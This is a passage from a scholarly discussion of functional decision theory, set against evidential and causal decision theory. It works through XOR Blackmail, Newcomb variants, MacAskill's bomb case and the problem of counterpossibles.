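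In a case from James Joyce that Levinstein and Soares discuss, a lesion affects the decision itself. A citizen must decide whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while one in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and not shooting 0. Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT assigns shooting an expected value of about −16.7 and recommends not shooting.

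Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion can change whether a person acts on the output of FDT's function, but it can't change what the function returns for a given input, just as it can't change a sum. In their model, hard wiring determines the choice with probability y, in a direction that depends on the lesion, and FDT's output determines it with probability 1 − y. When FDT is in control, the chance of having the lesion is still one in five, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Shooting therefore adds 2 × (1 − y) to the overall expected value, and FDT recommends it. If people who shoot do badly on average, on this view it is because so many of them would have shot whatever FDT recommended. Levinstein and Soares add that filling in the details of the case differently would lead to other verdicts.

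### XOR Blackmail

Critics of EDT need a case that the tickle defence can't resolve. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Levinstein and Soares, use XOR Blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter, which explains this rule, and must decide whether to pay.

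In an invented example that shows the rule's effect, 1 percent of houses have termites and the predictor is always right.

| | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who would pay | 10, no letter | 990, letter, each pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| 1,000 people who would refuse | 10, letter | 990, no letter | $10,000 |

Termites are equally common in both rows, so willingness to pay is uncorrelated with termites in the population as a whole. But among the 1,000 people who receive a letter, the 990 who pay all have sound houses and the 10 who refuse all have termites. The predictor has produced a perfect correlation just by choosing whom to write to. A college could do the same by admitting only applicants who are good at exactly one of mathematics and football. None of its students would have both talents, even if the talents were unrelated among the applicants.

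EDT uses the correlation among recipients. Given the letter, someone who pays is certain to have no termites and loses $1,000, while someone who refuses is certain to have them and loses $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. If the predictor is right only 90 percent of the time, the chance of termites given the letter is about 0.1 percent for someone who pays and 8.3 percent for someone who refuses, and paying still has a far higher expected value.

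Under CDT the chance of termites is the same for both acts, so paying wastes $1,000. FDT also recommends refusing, but by another route. The output of the procedure affects who receives the letter and has no effect on who has termites. If t is the probability of termites, a procedure that pays loses

t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

and one that refuses loses t × $1,000,000. (Levinstein and Soares subtract the $1,000 whether or not there are termites, although someone who would pay never gets the letter if there are. The correction shrinks the margin slightly and leaves the verdict alone.)

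The tickle defence does not help EDT here. A homeowner may know her own desires perfectly and be nearly certain that she will pay, but refusing would still give her evidence about the house. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would stop paying only if she gave paying a probability of zero and so could no longer consider it.

An evidential decision theorist can still defend paying by comparing only people who have received the letter, since those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. Ahmed defended EDT's baseball bets the same way. But before any letter arrives, EDT itself favours a policy of refusing. With the numbers above, a follower of EDT should then give up to $990 for a device that stops them from paying later.

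The correlation in XOR Blackmail is as strong as the one in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and EDT acts on it in both cases, recommending paying in the first and one-boxing in the second. FDT also recommends one-boxing but refuses to pay, because the decision procedure's output affects whether the million is in the box but not whether there are termites.

### Choosing against what one can see

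FDT also uses evidence differently from EDT and CDT, in which a chooser who observes something updates their probabilities. Under FDT, an observation becomes part of the input x, so it changes which output the chooser is setting. When the chooser supposes a different output, they may have to suppose that they would never have made the observation.

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one of them only if she predicts that the chooser would take just that box on seeing the money. When the chooser sees the million, EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT recommends taking only the box with the million, because an agent whose decision procedure is to take both on seeing the million will almost always find that box empty.

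MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a case with higher stakes. The chooser must take one of two boxes and will never meet a predictor again. Left visibly contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death if they take it. Right costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the chooser and put the bomb in Left only if she forecast Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she forecast Right. FDT recommends Left unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars, because a chooser whose procedure returns "Left" almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect the minimal principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

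Schwarz makes the same complaint more mildly. He argues that a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once should pay. It doesn't matter that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

Abram Demski defends FDT by appealing to the odds stated in the bomb problem. On this defense, a chooser who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor. The bet was still a good one, and in Demski's view that settles what the decision procedure should return. This makes FDT consistent, but the chooser, unlike a gambler who has already lost, can still pay the $100 and live.

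XOR Blackmail doesn't support FDT's treatment of observations, because CDT gets the same answer while taking the letter fully into account. Someone could accept FDT's view of which correlations count and still reject how it treats observations.

### Predictors that don't model the chooser

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing in most Newcomb problems. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might go by the chooser's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the chooser's favourite shade of green, expecting that to tempt them into taking it. None of these methods involves anything like running the chooser's decision procedure, so FDT would treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT.

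Levinstein and Soares accept the verdict. In their example, 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour also takes both. Demski, too, thinks it is far from clear that one should take one box against a predictor with such weak methods. He thinks FDT need favour one box only when the forecast depends on the chooser's decision function, and not when the act is merely evidence of the forecast. MacAskill thinks this concedes too much, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

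The argument from riches does not depend on the predictor's method, but people's intuitions may well be sensitive to it. Neal's group-based predictors, which use birthplace or library records, presumably make two-boxing more attractive to many readers than a brain scan does. If so, some one-boxers would already want to distinguish between these kinds of predictor, as FDT does. But not every one-boxer will accept the distinction, and followers of EDT in particular will see no reason for it.

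It is harder to say which correlations run through a decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares also discuss a version of the story of the man who meets Death, in which Death finds people by consulting a reliable appointment book and needn't understand how they think. Levinstein and Soares hold that the book's entry depends on the person's decision procedure as long as the book is reliable, however the entry was produced. But eye colour can also reliably predict a choice. The difference must be that if the procedure had returned something else, the book would have contained a different entry, while the chooser's eyes would still have been blue. That is plausible, but it uses the notion of dependence without explaining it, and Levinstein and Soares grant that FDT needs a more general theory of when a forecast depends on a procedure.

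Statistics about a group can also depend partly on how one member reasons. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots, including the chooser, read a certain fairy tale as children and take both boxes because of it. If the chooser's reasoning had led to one box, theirs might have too. That would shift the figures for Scots by ten percentage points, which may or may not be enough to change a forecast based on them.

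### Whether the verdict jumps

If some correlations count fully and others not at all, FDT's verdict should change abruptly somewhere in between. MacAskill imagines a physical process, S, that works like the lesion. It gives people a tendency to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a statistical link and recommends taking both boxes. Now add an observer who examines S, infers that the person will take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's followers will want to take one box, since somebody is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding an observer should matter so much. The observer might understand what they are doing only partly or not at all, and FDT's verdict would have to switch at some level of sophistication.

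In another sequence there is no observer, and S itself becomes slightly more complicated at each step until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change changes the right answer from taking both boxes to taking only one.

The observer is a smaller problem for FDT than MacAskill supposes. Someone who fills the box according to S is in the same position as someone who fills it according to eye colour, and Levinstein and Soares recommend taking both boxes in that case. FDT's verdict is based on whether the forecast depends on the procedure's output, regardless of how much the forecaster understands. The sequence of cases in which S gradually becomes a model of the chooser is the more serious problem.

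Demski is puzzled by the complaint, because under any theory that compares expected values, a small change can reverse the recommendation when two acts are close in value, such as 0.999 and 1. A follower of CDT who is unsure about the causal structure of a problem will also switch acts at some exact probability.

In Demski's examples, though, the options are almost equally good when the recommendation changes, so a mistake there makes almost no difference. In MacAskill's sequence, one option can be much better than the other at that point. With the usual prizes and 99 percent accuracy throughout, two-boxing could go from $1,000 better than one-boxing to $979,000 worse under FDT in one step, while the scores under EDT and CDT stay the same. Demski's reply works only if the dependence between procedure and forecast can come in degrees.

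### A predictor who sometimes models the procedure

An invented example, which comes from neither MacAskill nor Demski, shows what FDT does when the dependence is partial. With probability m, the predictor works through an exact model of the chooser's procedure, so that the forecast matches its output. Otherwise she goes by facts that the procedure doesn't affect, such as birthplace, and in that case forecasts one box with probability b. M is again the prize in the opaque box, and K is the sure money. FDT keeps b the same for both outputs, so one-boxing scores

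m × M + (1 − m) × b × M

and two-boxing scores

(1 − m) × b × M + K.

The terms with b cancel, and FDT recommends one box when

m > K/M

With the usual prizes, one genuine model in a thousand forecasts is enough to make FDT indifferent. Suppose the forecasts based on facts about birthplace are just accurate enough to keep the predictor's overall accuracy at 0.99. Those facts may be excellent evidence, but they don't affect the result.

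| m | One-boxing minus two-boxing, FDT | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.98 | $979,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |

FDT agrees with CDT in the top row and with EDT in the bottom row, where the other facts predict no better than a coin toss. Between those rows, its margin rises linearly through zero.

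More generally, let f1 be the probability of the million on the supposition that the procedure returns "one box", and let f2 be the probability on the supposition that it returns "both". FDT recommends one box when f1 − f2 exceeds K/M, which has the same form as EDT's and CDT's conditions.

This answers MacAskill if the chooser doesn't know how the predictor works, since m can then be a credence. Someone moving along MacAskill's sequence, unsure where modelling begins, would gradually become more confident that it had begun, and would switch to one box very early. But if there is a sharp fact about where modelling begins and the chooser knows it, m goes from 0 to 1 in one step, and FDT's verdict jumps too. To avoid that jump, a crude model would have to produce a small difference between f1 and f2, and a better model a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the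 dependence without eliminating it, and Levinstein and Soares want an agent's output to vary together with that of a decent approximation. Neither paper gives a measure of similarity that would determine how large the difference between f1 and f2 should be.

The low threshold also owes a lot to the prizes. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, both prisoners get five years if they confess and one year if they stay silent, and if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Say that the other prisoner shares the chooser's procedure with probability m, and otherwise stays silent with probability c. Silence saves four years if they share it. If they don't, silence costs one year when the other is silent and five when the other confesses. FDT therefore recommends silence when

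4m > (1 − m) × (5 − 4c)

The threshold for m is 5/9 if an unrelated prisoner would certainly confess, 3/7 if the chances are even, and 1/5 if the prisoner would certainly stay silent. With these stakes, a vague resemblance between two people's ways of thinking would not meet the threshold.

Partial similarity can produce stranger verdicts, as in Schwarz's Procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "no children", he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose a miserable life is worth 60, a happy childless one 100 and non-existence 0. Suppose also that the father's choice matches the output of the son's procedure with probability m, and that otherwise the father has the child regardless.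 FDT then recommends having children when 60 > (1 − m) × 100, that is, when m is above 0.4.

A reader defending FDT replied to Schwarz that the story breaks down if every ancestor reasons this way and none can differ from the others, because the regress has no starting point. Schwarz answered that he never meant the father's choice to match the man's with certainty. The man makes himself miserable for the sake of existing, though he certainly exists already. As in the bomb case, FDT's defenders can only say that the procedure is good when judged from before he was born.

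### When two systems compute the same function

All of these calculations depend on there being a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It computes the negative of each ordinary answer if its users read the minus sign as we do, but the same answers in a different notation if they read it the opposite way. Nothing in its circuits determines which description is correct. He concludes that whether a predictor has run the chooser's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

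The calculator example is weaker than it looks. On either interpretation, if the ordinary machine's sum had been different, the foreign machine's would have been too. Similarly, a predictor who wrote "both" in her notes whenever she expected one-boxing could still fill the box correctly. FDT could therefore drop the same-function requirement and require only that the forecast vary with the procedure's output.

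MacAskill raises a further objection that this doesn't address. On most accounts of physical computation, a great many systems compute a great many functions at once, because physical states can be mapped onto computational ones in so many ways. Under one such mapping, some part of the American economy might happen to match the chooser's procedure. A follower of FDT who supposed that the procedure had a different output would then have to suppose that the economy was different too.

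Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence, and that finding one is a big challenge. He is willing to rely on facts about computation because he thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, require them anyway. He also suggests that the structure of dependence could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many decision theorists. That would make FDT usable, but two people who follow it and have the same evidence could then disagree about whether to take one box without either being mistaken.

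### Supposing that a function had a different output

A function that returns "one box" for a given input does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, a follower of FDT must therefore suppose that the function returns "two boxes" for that same input, which is impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles.

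Schwarz explains that the gap matters because FDT can't reason from impossible suppositions the way mathematicians do when they prove something by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so on the supposition that the function returned "both", the box would be empty, and it would also contain a million and a round square. MacAskill raises a similar problem by asking what the world would be like if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. He thinks the laws of physics would be so different that there would be no atoms, and therefore no boxes.

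A follower of FDT could try to keep ordinary arithmetic and suppose that only the function's output is different. Schwarz objects that her probabilities would then be incoherent, because she would be certain of the basic truths of arithmetic, which entail that the function returns "one box", and also certain that it returns "both". He also asks whether the function's outputs for other inputs would change too. If they can, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

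Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. People also manage to think about what others would have predicted if their own decisions had been different. FDT needs only answers to narrow questions about how a forecast would change, not a general theory of impossible worlds. For now, the theory takes the graph of dependencies as given, as Pearl's version of CDT does with a causal graph.

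The comparison with mathematicians helps only up to a point. Mathematicians don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so as far as they know it could be false. A chooser who is still deliberating is in a similar position about her own output. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a competent follower of FDT to be practically certain that she will take one box, and she must still be able to suppose that she will take both. The comparison with causal graphs is also imperfect, as they admit. Scientists can run experiments to find out what causes what, but nobody has an equivalent method for finding out what depends on a function's output.

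Demski reports some progress with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. So far, however, it has yielded conditionals closer to EDT's than to the ones FDT needs. There are also toy models in which an agent considers what it can prove would follow from each act. Demski calls the difficulty grave and would consider it damning if any other theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because a causal decision theorist who thinks the physical world is fundamentally mathematical must also suppose mathematical falsehoods whenever they imagine acting differently.

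A simpler option would be to suppose something that could have been true. Schwarz asks why the chooser can't just suppose that they are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, since such agents are possible and a good predictor would have recognised one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, that the chooser imagine using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor modelled the function the chooser really uses. To get the right forecast, the chooser must also imagine the predictor responding as though that function had behaved differently, which again means supposing something impossible.

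Their argument is less decisive against Schwarz's version. If the chooser had always been a two-boxer, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and predicted two-boxing, and no mathematical fact would have to be different. The supposition is then about the chooser's disposition, which causes the forecast in the ordinary way, and it gives the usual one-boxing verdict in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't cover twins who merely reason alike, because changing one twin's disposition would not change the other's. To reach FDT's verdict in that case, the chooser has to suppose a change in the function that both twins compute.
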